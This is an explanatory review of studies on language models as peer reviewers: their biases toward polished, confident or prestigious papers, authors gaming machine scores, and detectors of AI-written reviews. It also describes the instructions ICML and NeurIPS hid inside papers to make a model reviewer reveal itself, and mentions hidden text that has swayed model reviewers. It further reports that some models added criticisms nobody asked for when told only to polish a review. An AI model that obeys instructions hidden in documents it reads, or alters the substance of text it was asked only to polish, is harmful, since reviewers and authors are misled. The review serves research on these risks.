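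Awuni and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The judge assigned each word or part of a word in a related model's answer about twice the probability it assigned to one in an unrelated model's answer. When they adjusted for this, the measured family preference fell by 61%. But answers from related models may share other qualities that the judge favours, so this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

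Other experiments provide evidence against the familiarity explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at answers that were highly predictable to the judge. It still found a clear preference for the judge's own model's answers on coding problems, although the preference was close to zero on health questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences of style by having models judge selections they had made instead of text they had written. A model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, but its preference for them was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

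The evidence that recognition causes this favouritism is also mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* asked models which answers were their own and found much more favouritism towards those they recognised. However, a model might guess that an answer is its own because the answer looks good. Both Panickssery's study and the one on labels found that telling a model it had written a text could change its judgement, whoever the real author was. But a manuscript normally carries no such label, and Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent ability among models to recognise their own text. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain any such favouritism in peer review.

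*Beyond the Surface* (2025) explored reducing models' preference for their own answers by changing either the style of the answers or the data used in the later stages of training. Style seems to matter more. Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the preference by a third to a half. The rest could come from content, such as which points a model includes.

People also like some features of the prose that models favour. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve passages from computational linguistics papers and asked 20 experts to rate the results. Overall, the experts found the revised passages clearer and more exciting, even though many of them had negative views of such tools. So when a reviewing model scores a polished paper higher, part of the increase may reflect clarity that a human reviewer would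 also have rewarded.

A shared preference for familiar, polished prose therefore best explains the evidence. But most of these experiments used short answers or summaries, whereas a scientific paper has methods and results that should count for more than its style.

### Papers written entirely by a model

*LLM-REVal* tested whole papers, starting with 100 real ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. For each submission, one DeepSeek model devised a new idea from its keywords and another wrote the paper. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed all 200 papers, each acting in turn as the reviewers, the authors replying to criticism, and the area chair. A paper passed if its average score was at least 6 out of 10.

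| Reviewing model | Average score, human papers | Average score, model-written papers | Passed, human papers | Passed, model-written papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

Small gaps in average score, of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.14 points, had a large effect on which papers passed. With Gemini, the 0.14-point gap came with a pass rate 24 percentage points higher. Many scores must have been close to the pass mark of 6, where a slight advantage decides whether a paper passes.

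The table shows little sign of family preference. If models favoured papers from their own family, the DeepSeek reviewer should have favoured papers written by DeepSeek models the most, but GPT-5.5 had a wider gap in average score and Gemini a wider one in pass rates.

But these papers differed from the human ones in much more than their prose. Running the experiments would have cost too much, so the writing system predicted the results. The researchers capped each predicted improvement over earlier methods at the improvement in the matching human paper. Predicted results can still be tidier than real ones, with no failed runs to explain. The ideas or the results may have influenced the reviewing models more than the writing did. Whatever the reason, it is alarming that up to 71% of papers about experiments nobody had run could pass.

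To see whether people agreed with the models, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead and asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to choose the better paper. Two of them judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the model's in 10 (33.3%), and called three ties. The difference could easily be due to chance. Disagreement was also more likely in these pairs than in the others, because the reviewing models are most likely to have overrated the model's paper where its lead was largest. The check suggests that models overrated some papers, but it can't show how often they did so across all 100 pairs.

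Another test in *LLM-REVal* comes closer to isolating the effect of prose. A model rewrote human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the reported results or other content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain is larger than two of the three gaps in the main experiment, which suggests that writing style could account for a good part of those gaps. It would also have brought many papers close to a passing score. But clearer prose may deserve a slightly higher score, and human reviewers did not score the polished versions.

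The features of the prose that matter are harder to identify. The model-written papers were shorter and used a more varied vocabulary, with 43% distinct words compared with 26% in the human papers. Some of that difference is an artefact of length, because shorter texts repeat fewer words. Miletić and Falk, however, found less varied vocabulary in text that models had edited.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored papers about failures, risks or fairness 0.475 points lower than equally rated papers on new methods, and DeepSeek scored them 0.313 points lower. Several rounds of revision didn't reliably raise scores, and GPT-5.5's average for a group of persistently low-scoring papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that training models to give positive responses leads them to mark down papers that dwell on harms. The penalty is larger than the gain from polishing, and it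 would affect authors whatever tools they used to write.

### 125,000 reviews by real reviewers

The ICML trial by Kim and colleagues couldn't show whether some papers gained from assisted reviewing while others lost. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for such differences in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a model, and classed the text as model-assisted if the share was above 15%. By that standard, 27% of reviews and 3% of papers at ICLR 2025 were model-assisted.

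The average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 seem to show favouritism.

| Paper | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Model-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Both kinds of paper scored higher with a model-assisted review, but model-assisted papers gained more. Sharma and colleagues used a regression to measure the extra gain:

rating = b0 + b1 × paper + b2 × review + b3 × paper × review

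Here "paper" is 1 if the paper is model-assisted and 0 if not, and "review" works the same way. The full version also adjusts for research area. The coefficients have the following meanings:

- b0 is the expected rating when both paper and review are human.
- b1 is the difference in rating for a model-assisted paper with a human review. The averages above put it near −1.
- b2 is what a human paper gains from a model-assisted review, which was 0.253 points.
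- b3 is the extra gain for a model-assisted paper, because "paper × review" equals 1 only when both are model-assisted. It was 0.376 points.

A model-assisted paper therefore gained 0.629 points (0.253 + 0.376) from a model-assisted review. If the comparison were fair, b3 would measure how much these reviews favoured model-assisted papers.

But the regression compares different papers, and the model-assisted papers that received model-assisted reviews may have been better than those that received only human reviews. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared ratings within each of the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. Ratings in model-assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher than in human reviews for model-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for human papers. The extra gain for model-assisted papers fell from 0.376 to 0.096 and was no longer statistically significant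 (p = 0.058).

Most of what remained seems to be leniency towards weak papers. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the other reviews. Where that review gave a rating of 3 or less, model-assisted reviews scored the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did. For better papers, the difference was close to zero. Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest group and 2.2% of the highest, so they benefited more from a leniency that applied to all weak papers.

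About 52% of the model-assisted papers in this comparison were in the lowest group, compared with 27% of the human papers. If only papers in that group gain, and they gain 0.45 points, model-assisted papers would gain roughly 0.11 points more on average than human papers. This is close to the 0.096 found within papers. The other 0.28 points of b3 presumably came from comparing different papers.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that model-assisted reviews don't treat model-assisted papers specially. That is probably right, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. One review is a noisy measure of quality, and the comparison by quality included only 333 model-assisted papers. When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately for each quality group, the extra gain, b3, was still about 0.5 for middling papers. Among accepted papers, b3 was 0.134 and not significant, but ratings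 help to decide which papers are accepted, so looking only at those papers removes many of the cases in which one review was favourable and another harsh.

As with the generous machine reviews at ICLR 2026, the leniency may come from the kind of reviewer who uses a model rather than from the model itself. This would explain why ICML found no difference when it assigned the rules at random. Whatever the cause, higher ratings for weak papers make them harder to tell from good ones.

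### Rating compression

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review several hundred of the papers without human involvement. Almost all its ratings were 6 or 7, however good the paper was. This rating compression makes the scores nearly useless for screening, because a cut-off of 5 would let almost every paper through and a cut-off of 6.5 would divide papers largely by chance.

A reviewer whose ratings vary little can also appear to favour model-assisted papers if human reviewers rate those papers lower. Human reviewers at ICLR rated them about one point lower than human-written papers on average, so a reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would appear to favour them by about one point despite treating all papers alike. GPT-4o rated model-assisted ICLR papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did and human-written papers 1.62 points higher, a difference of 0.63 points. Because that difference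 is less than one point, GPT-4o's own ratings must have been slightly lower for model-assisted papers, if the sample resembled the rest of the conference.

A model that is lenient in one role can be harsh in another. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide as an area chair would, it accepted 19% of the papers, while the conference had accepted 47%. But among real area chairs, those whose meta-reviews showed signs of model use had about 24% higher odds of accepting papers with similar ratings than other area chairs did. They were therefore not just copying verdicts from a model like GPT-4o. Some may have used a model mainly to write up acceptances, which need less argument.

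Baumann and colleagues measured how informative machine ratings are, using 8,015 ICLR papers with at least one human and one machine-written review. The average human rating ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for machine-written reviews. This comparison is fairer than most because area chairs saw both kinds of review before deciding. It still favours the human reviews, because there were more of them and averaging more reviews reduces noise.

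### Why the studies seem to disagree

LLM-REVal found that reviewing models favoured model-written papers, while Sharma and colleagues found little favouritism in real reviews. This is partly because a person decided each score in Sharma's data, whereas nobody moderated the models' scores in LLM-REVal. A reviewer who uses a model can ignore its praise, or use it only to improve the English of their criticisms.

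The papers also differed. Sharma's model-assisted papers reported work by real researchers who had used a model for some of the writing, whereas a model had invented LLM-REVal's papers, including their ideas and results. A reviewing model might favour the invented papers mainly for their ideas rather than their prose.

The polishing test is closer to what Sharma's authors did, but it still raised scores by 0.25 points. This needn't conflict with a small b3, which measures only whether model-assisted reviews favour such papers more than human reviews do. If people reward polish too, as Miletić and Falk's experts did, b3 can be zero even though polishing raises scores.

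Newer models may also have different faults. GPT-4o's ratings were far too high, but GPT-5.5 gave the human papers in LLM-REVal an average of 5.44, close to their real average of about 5.41. This looks like progress on leniency, at least with that elaborate reviewing procedure. But pass rates jump with tiny differences in score, which suggests that scores still bunch together, especially with DeepSeek and Gemini.

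A preference for model-like prose seems most harmful when screening is fully automatic and uses a fixed cut-off near where scores cluster. It should do much less harm when a model helps someone who has read the paper.

### Writing for the screener

Authors will notice if a certain kind of writing gets better scores. A score that tracks quality today may stop doing so when authors revise their papers to raise it. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

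Baumann and colleagues found that automatically rewriting papers, without any new experiments, raised their machine scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The rewriting also made the papers more alike. The researchers describe most of the changes as stylistic, but the rewriting sometimes added interpretations that the results didn't support. A human reviewer might have marked those papers down.

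Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, found a smaller effect from editing in 984 computational linguistics papers. After ten rounds of surface edits, the machine score had risen for 36% of papers and fallen for 22%. When the researchers repeatedly scored unedited papers to measure variation between runs, the score rose for 27% and fell for 28%. A looser form of editing based on Baumann's made no significant difference by their strict standard.

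The results may differ partly because Hatzel and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, for both editing and reviewing. They also suspect that Baumann's instructions allowed deeper changes. Surprisingly, allowing the editing model to invent evidence worked less well than surface edits, perhaps because the inventions contradicted the rest of the paper or because the model rarely invented any. *Style over Substance?* found that more confident wording could also raise scores.

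Some of this rewriting improves papers. *LLM-REVal* checked 174 complaints from machine reviews that authors could have fixed by changing the text, and found that the revisions had dealt with 81 of them. A screener that encourages authors to define their terms and explain their methods helps readers. But the score can also rise without any such improvement, and an editor can't tell from the score which has happened.

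If every author polished their papers equally with a language model, a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers would rank them much as before. Until then, authors who don't polish are at a disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues call this a "gate tax", the price of access to a good model for anyone who wants fair treatment. A well-funded laboratory may easily afford the software, but some authors have no access to the best models and others don't want a machine to rewrite their work. Polish that helps a paper with one screener could also trigger the detector at a venue that rejects machine-written papers.

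Authors could also learn to play down risks and failures. In LLM-REVal, human papers scored lower the more their abstracts used words associated with risks and failures, while model-written papers, whose tone stayed positive, scored higher as such words became more common. A researcher who has found that a medical system fails for some patients might learn to present the work as a promising way to improve the system. Editors would then receive fewer papers that state such failures plainly.

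## Do author identity and confident wording change the score?

When a model polishes a paper, it changes many features of the prose at once, so a higher score doesn't show which feature caused it. *Style over Substance?* tested two features separately: how certain the authors sound, and how closely their English resembles a native speaker's. Other researchers changed only the author's name, institution or record.

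### One paper in four versions

The experiment used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways: more confident, more cautious, more native-like and less native-like. Six models then scored the anonymous versions from 1 to 10.

The cautious version had more hedges, words such as "may" and "suggests" that signal doubt. The confident version had fewer hedges and more boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". The less native-like version had a narrower vocabulary and fewer stock academic phrases, but no grammatical mistakes.

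Claude was told not to change any claim, number, citation or technical term. Software then compared the versions with the originals. Passages scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, and 57% to 80% of sentences were unchanged, depending on the version.

The table gives the share of papers for which each version got the higher score. The remaining papers were ties.

| Reviewing model | Confident / cautious version higher | Gap in average score | Native-like / less native-like version higher |
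|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% / 8% | 0.14 | 17% / 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% / 6% | 0.41 | 19% / 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% / 27% | 0.22 | 33% / 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% / 9% | 0.51 | 24% / 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% / 10% | 0.31 | 19% / 17% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% / 19% | 0.78 | 37% / 34% |

All six models more often gave the higher score to the confident version, and these differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. Native-like English did not significantly change any model's overall rating.

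The effect of confidence was large enough to change decisions. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. The corresponding figures for the two kinds of English were 7.5% and 8.5%, which gives a rough idea of how often chance alone moves a paper across the pass mark.

The result for English could have meant that the rewrites were too subtle to notice. To check, the researchers told the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. Four of the six then clearly preferred the native-like version, so they could detect the difference, but it didn't normally affect the rating. Four models did give native-like papers slightly higher marks for clarity, which seems reasonable. The experiment didn't cover papers with real language errors, which many authors would most want a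 model to fix.

### Does a hedge carry information?

"The drug may lower blood pressure" is a weaker claim than "the drug lowers blood pressure". A reviewer could fairly score it lower, so the models may have been responding to content.

The researchers mainly checked this with AlignScore, which estimates whether two texts are factually consistent. The cautious version scored 0.895, the lowest of the four, and the confident version scored 0.965. After the researchers deleted hedges and boosters, the cautious version's score rose to 0.935. This shows that the rest of the text had changed little, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the deleted words are the ones in dispute. One published example changes "while preserving its underlying research content" to "while seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim because an attempt can fail.

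The scores for individual criteria are better evidence of bias. All six models rated the experiments as more convincing support for the claims in the confident version. If the models had read the hedges literally, as making the claims weaker, the cautious version should have scored at least as well on this criterion, because the same results support a modest claim more easily than a bold one.

Even so, the experiment mostly tested very heavy hedging, so "confidence" may be the wrong name for what the models responded to. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident version had 0.8, and the cautious version had 13.6, about nine times as many as the original. Hedging that heavy might irritate a human reviewer too.

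Further tests with three of the models support this reading. Adding hedges to the confident version lowered its scores from all three. Removing the extra boosters lowered scores only with Claude, and adding boosters to the cautious version lowered that version's scores. The confident version scored significantly higher than the original papers with only two of the six models, and significantly lower with two others. This comparison with the originals is confounded because Claude Opus 5 also removed every mention of an appendix from the rewrites, which could make a paper look less thorough. Heavy hedging will probably lower an author's score more than bold wording will raise it.

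A penalty for hedging could still do harm, because careful authors hedge for good reasons. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, found that overstated claims contained more words such as "will", "fully" and "exactly". A screener that penalises hedging may therefore favour authors who overclaim. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that claims were worded most weakly in the humanities and social sciences and most strongly in the formal sciences. If the penalty carries over from machine learning papers to grant proposals, a funder that used such a screener to rank all fields together would put those with weaker wording at a disadvantage.

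### Changing the author

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested whether an author's identity affects how models assess a paper. The researchers gave nine models 252 papers from ICLR 2025, each with one invented author. For each paper, they varied the author's affiliation among eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and ETH Zurich, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos and the University of Rostock. In separate tests they changed the author's gender, seniority or publication record.

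They measured ratings in two ways. The stated rating is the whole number the model writes. The underlying rating is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, a model that gives "6" a 60% chance and "5" a 40% chance has an underlying rating of 5.6. If naming a more famous institution raises the chance of "6" to 70%, the underlying rating rises to 5.7, but the most likely stated rating is still 6.

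The table shows how often accepted papers got the higher rating with a stronger or weaker institution. The researchers couldn't measure underlying ratings for the last two models.

| Model | Stated rating: stronger / weaker higher | Underlying rating: stronger / weaker higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% | 68.6% / 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% | 56.8% / 27.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% | 49.8% / 29.6% |
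| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% / 6.2% | – |

All nine models favoured the stronger institutions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suspect that training meant to make models fair hides this preference without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation for why the preference is hidden, because a slight preference will rarely change a whole-number rating. A difference of only 0.01 points in the underlying ratings also counts as a win, so the 68.6% figure shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one. Even a small preference could affect a venue that averages many runs, since averaging recovers small differences that rounding hides in a single rating.

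Gemini also moved 17.5% of anonymous papers from acceptance to rejection when the researchers added a weaker institution, compared with 10.3% when they added a stronger one. Part of this may reflect nationality, because the researchers matched author names to the institutions' countries.

Four of the models also rated at least a quarter of accepted papers higher under a senior researcher's name than under an undergraduate's, while the reverse was rare. A record of 100 papers at top venues raised ratings in every model. The effects of gender were smaller, with some favoring women and others favoring men. With authors at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, Mistral Small rated the woman's version of an accepted paper higher 10.1% of the time and the man's 5.1%.

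Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret some of these cases as over-correction, in which a model compensates for the author's presumed disadvantage. In a few reviews, authors from little-known institutions got the benefit of the doubt, for instance because the paper might be their first. Other reviews openly favored prestige, as in "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

The other audit found smaller effects. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for ten published papers. They combined 40 author names with Harvard, Stanford and a less prestigious public university near each, and collected 402,500 responses. A less prestigious affiliation lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%. It had no significant effect on desk rejections.

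Gender and race changed scores by 0.3% or less on average, but the effect of gender depended on the university's prestige. The gap between women's and men's chances of a rejection recommendation was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. These estimates are precise for the ten papers because there were so many responses, but ten papers can't represent everything a journal receives. All ten had also been good enough to publish, so few were near the point where a small change in score would matter.

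### Repeats on newer models

The models in both audits are old, but a preference for prestige persists in several newer ones. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 600 papers from ICLR 2026 with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol, gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous researcher with over 100,000 citations instead of "a less established researcher".

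ICLR's scale goes up in steps of two, so a rise of half a point means roughly one paper in four moves up a step. Showing the models the full paper instead of the abstract and introduction didn't shrink the effect. But its average size across models is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues report 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another that seems to use the same prompt and text. Also, few real submissions would describe an author so bluntly.

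*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found that institution had no effect on the scores two open models gave 165 ICLR papers. However, when the models had only the text, both gave clear rejects and clear accepts nearly the same score, about 7 out of 10. A model that hardly responds to quality may not respond to prestige either. The less prestigious institutions were also fictitious, so the models couldn't have learned anything about their reputations.

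Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked the newest models in these tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, to score the writing in four of his own documents. He changed only a name in the filename. On average, "Chen" scored about 0.05 points lower than "Sergey" with Claude and Gemini, and the same with GPT. But with Gemini, "Chen" scored 0.24 points higher on an exam answer and 0.35 lower on a book extract. None of the documents was a research paper, so the differences may not be the same size in peer review. Gemini's results still show why an average difference near zero can't rule out bias against particular submissions.

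### The same biases in people

Human reviewers favour prestige too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptances for authors at top-ranked institutions. The evidence on gender is again mixed. Howell and colleagues also cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of author identity among ICLR's human reviewers. ICLR hides authors' names, but authors may post their papers publicly before review, so reviewers can look them up. Zhao and colleagues ranked institutions in ten tiers. Ratings rose by 0.050 points per tier for papers that weren't public before the decisions and by 0.071 for papers that were public before review. Across all ten tiers, this 0.021-point gap adds up to about 0.19 points.

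The human figure is at the bottom of the range for the four models, but this doesn't show that models are more biased. The researchers told the models about the author's reputation, while many human reviewers may never have looked up the author. The human figure could also be too high, because authors who post early tend to come from stronger institutions. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found no bias in human decisions on borderline papers at one venue, but its method could have missed small effects or bias earlier in the process.

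A fair comparison would give people and models the same papers with the same author details. Howell and colleagues did not do this, and neither did *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), which found that models favoured prominent male economists and elite institutions. It found a smaller gap between famous and little-known authors than an earlier experiment with human reviewers did, but those reviewers were judging an unpublished draft, so reputation could affect their verdict more.

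Models may be less likely than human reviewers to penalize non-native English. *Style over Substance?* cites preliminary evidence that human reviewers rated the same abstracts lower when the English seemed less native-like. The six models showed no such difference in their overall ratings of papers.

### What anonymous review removes and what it leaves

Anonymous review removes the name, institution and career details that these audits varied. It should work better for a model than for a person, because software can strip those details before the model reads anything, and a model without web access can't look them up. The "la Caixa" Foundation already withholds personal data from its classifiers. Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding rather than instructions to be fair. Other studies have found such instructions unreliable.

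Removing names may not hide authorship if a paper is already public. GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of Howell's ten papers without seeing the names, probably because its training data included early versions or news coverage. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers. Zhao and colleagues found that 37.8% of ICLR 2026 papers with a final decision had appeared as preprints before review began.

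A paper's topic can also reveal its author. In Gloire and Mitra (2026), *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, a model picked the right author from five candidates 42% of the time, using only the title and abstract. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, which is a better baseline than the 11% that graduate researchers scored. The model did much worse when the other candidates worked on very similar problems. In that test, it narrowed the five to an average of 2.78 candidates, who included the real author about 51% of the time, compared with about 56% if it had picked that many at random. The model had apparently learned who works on what, but couldn't distinguish between researchers in the same area.

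Anonymizing a manuscript also doesn't change its wording, so a cautious author would still get a lower score for hedging. It also doesn't remove hidden text, which has swayed language-model reviewers and is now forbidden by venues.

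## Can rules on model use be enforced?

Organisers can use hidden text too. In 2026 ICML put it in papers to catch reviewers who used a model after agreeing not to. Other conferences have relied on detectors. When a detector is wrong, an innocent reviewer may be accused of misconduct or an author may have a paper rejected.

### Marked papers at ICML

To enforce the conservative rule, which banned models, ICML's organisers hid instructions in each paper so that a model given the file would tend to use certain phrases in its review. A person then checked every review flagged for those phrases.

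ICML detected model use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model, and deleted those reviews. For 51 of these people, it detected model use in more than half of their reviews, so it deleted their other reviews too and removed them from the reviewer pool. ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their designated reviewers had broken the ban. Designated reviewers are authors who review in return for submitting, and they made up 398 of the 506 people. The other 108 had no current submission that depended on their reviewing.

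ICML calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that it had wrongly flagged any of the roughly 53,000 reviews covered by the ban. A match is therefore strong evidence that a model contributed to the review. It doesn't show how much the reviewer relied on the model, and ICML said it wasn't judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews.

The method misses far more people than it wrongly flags. The 506 offenders were between 4 and 5% of the reviewers under the ban, while 22.5% of those who answered the later survey admitted using a model. If that rate held for everyone ICML hadn't caught, ICML caught fewer than one in five of the people who broke the ban. Kim and colleagues report that the same test flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban and 2.9% under the permissive rule, where ICML took no action. The ban may have discouraged the most careless copying, but the two groups may have differed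 anyway because reviewers partly chose their own rule.

NeurIPS, which forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots, also hid prompts in its files in 2026 to catch AI-written reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, assumed the authors had added the hidden text to cheat and initially rejected their paper. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers tell reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who doesn't ask could still blame them. ICML's calculation doesn't include this kind of false accusation.

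Auer also objects that such a trap "presumes bad faith". Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, told The Transmitter that researchers at the conference had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

### Penalising co-authors

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that if reviewers neglect their duties, which include following the policy on models, the conference may reject every paper they have co-authored, "regardless of the merit of the submission". The argument is that each paper takes up other people's reviewing time, and the designated reviewer's work helps make up for it. Losing a paper is a much stronger deterrent than having a bad review deleted or being removed from the reviewer pool, since many people would be glad to review less.

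The penalty also falls on co-authors who did nothing wrong. A student could have a first paper rejected because a supervisor broke the rules when reviewing. Reviewing is confidential, so co-authors can't check whether a colleague is following the rules. ICML papers had at least three authors on average, so if the 497 rejected papers were typical, they had about a thousand authorships besides those of the designated reviewers.

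At ICML's overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, about 130 of the 497 papers would have been accepted. Authors can submit elsewhere, so the loss to the field is mostly a delay.

Respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues suggested rejecting offenders' own papers and barring offenders from reviewing or submitting for several years. A personal ban seems fairer if it applies only to future papers, because an offender can then warn potential co-authors. But it would be less of a deterrent to someone who already has a paper under review and no plans for another. One critic quoted in Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* said that ICML's penalties would "only demotivate all the reviewers", and predicted that people would avoid options that ban AI.

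### How often detectors are wrong

A hidden mark works only if the organisers add it before the reviewer opens the paper. A detector can examine any text afterwards, but it makes more mistakes.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. People had written 3,499 of them by 2017, before models could have helped, and seven models produced the rest. The models wrote some reviews from scratch, expanded a person's main points into others, and polished the grammar and flow of human reviews. Many venues allow only the polishing.

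The table shows how often three of the detectors labelled a review as fully machine-written, in the harder part of the test. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products, and Fast-DetectGPT was the best of the three open-source detectors.

| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| By a person, then polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
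| By a model, from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| By a model, from the paper and reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |

The commercial detectors are good at recognising fully machine-written reviews, and they usually don't mistake a polished human review for one. But even small error rates matter at a large conference. A 1% false-positive rate on 50,000 human reviews would produce 500 false accusations. A 3% rate, roughly that for polished reviews, would produce 1,500, and the rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram's developer reports for unaided human writing would produce five.

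A detector's flag is also weaker evidence when few reviews are machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 96% of machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 10,000 of 50,000 reviews are machine-written, it flags 9,600 correctly and 400 wrongly, so 4% of the flagged reviews are human. If only 500 are machine-written, it flags 480 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 51% of the flagged reviews are human. A flag is therefore less reliable at a conference whose reviewers mostly obey a ban.

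The risk for an honest reviewer also depends on which model they use. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. Some models also added new criticisms when Saha and colleagues asked only for polishing, especially if the models were given the paper as well as the review. A reviewer who doesn't check the result may submit criticisms they never made, while believing they have followed the rules.

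Saha and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't enforce a rule that permits model use only for polishing. That is right if a flag automatically leads to a penalty. A complete ban makes it easier to act on mixed human and machine text, since any model use breaks the rule, but detectors still miss a lot of this text. The detector Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human.

A conference might also find more suspected violations than it could handle. In the sample that Kim and colleagues tested, Pangram classified only 52.2% of reviews under ICML's ban as human-written. At that rate, about 25,000 reviews across the conference would be under suspicion, compared with the 795 that ICML acted on.

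### ICLR and the 21% estimate

In November 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that models had written some of the reviews of his ICLR paper. After he asked for help on social media, Pangram analysed the conference's 75,800 reviews, as Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports. Pangram estimated that about 15,900 of them (21%) were fully machine-written.

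Saha and colleagues think this figure is probably too high. Careful polishing can't explain much of the figure, because even if a model had polished every human review, a 3% error rate would account for only about three of the 21 percentage points. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes are a larger problem, because Pangram labels more than 90% of them as fully machine-written. The figure may therefore fail to distinguish reviewers who read the paper and wrote down their objections from those who never read it.

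Pangram also tested its detector on human reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of them fully machine-written. So the estimate is fairly good evidence that models produced the wording of about a fifth of the reviews, but weaker evidence that those reviewers had delegated the judgement.

ICLR's rules for 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In its first response, ICLR said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed model use. It planned to use detectors only to find papers worth checking, and to act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

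ICLR (2026) reports that the conference ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both had labelled a review as entirely machine-written. The chairs could treat this as one sign of low quality, and ICLR said it would remove reviewers from its pool if chairs repeatedly flagged their reviews as poor. In submissions, the organisers looked mainly for invented references. At least three people examined each suspect paper, and authors could appeal. ICLR rejected 779 papers for procedural and content violations of all kinds but gave no separate figure for undisclosed model use.

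Requiring two detectors to agree should reduce false flags. If each wrongly flags 3% of polished reviews and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only about one in a thousand of these reviews. Their errors probably overlap, since both may react to the same features of model-like prose. But a mistaken flag at ICLR first led an area chair to read the review, which is much less serious than a rejected paper. The drawback is that a poor machine-written review could survive if the area chair was too busy to deal with it.

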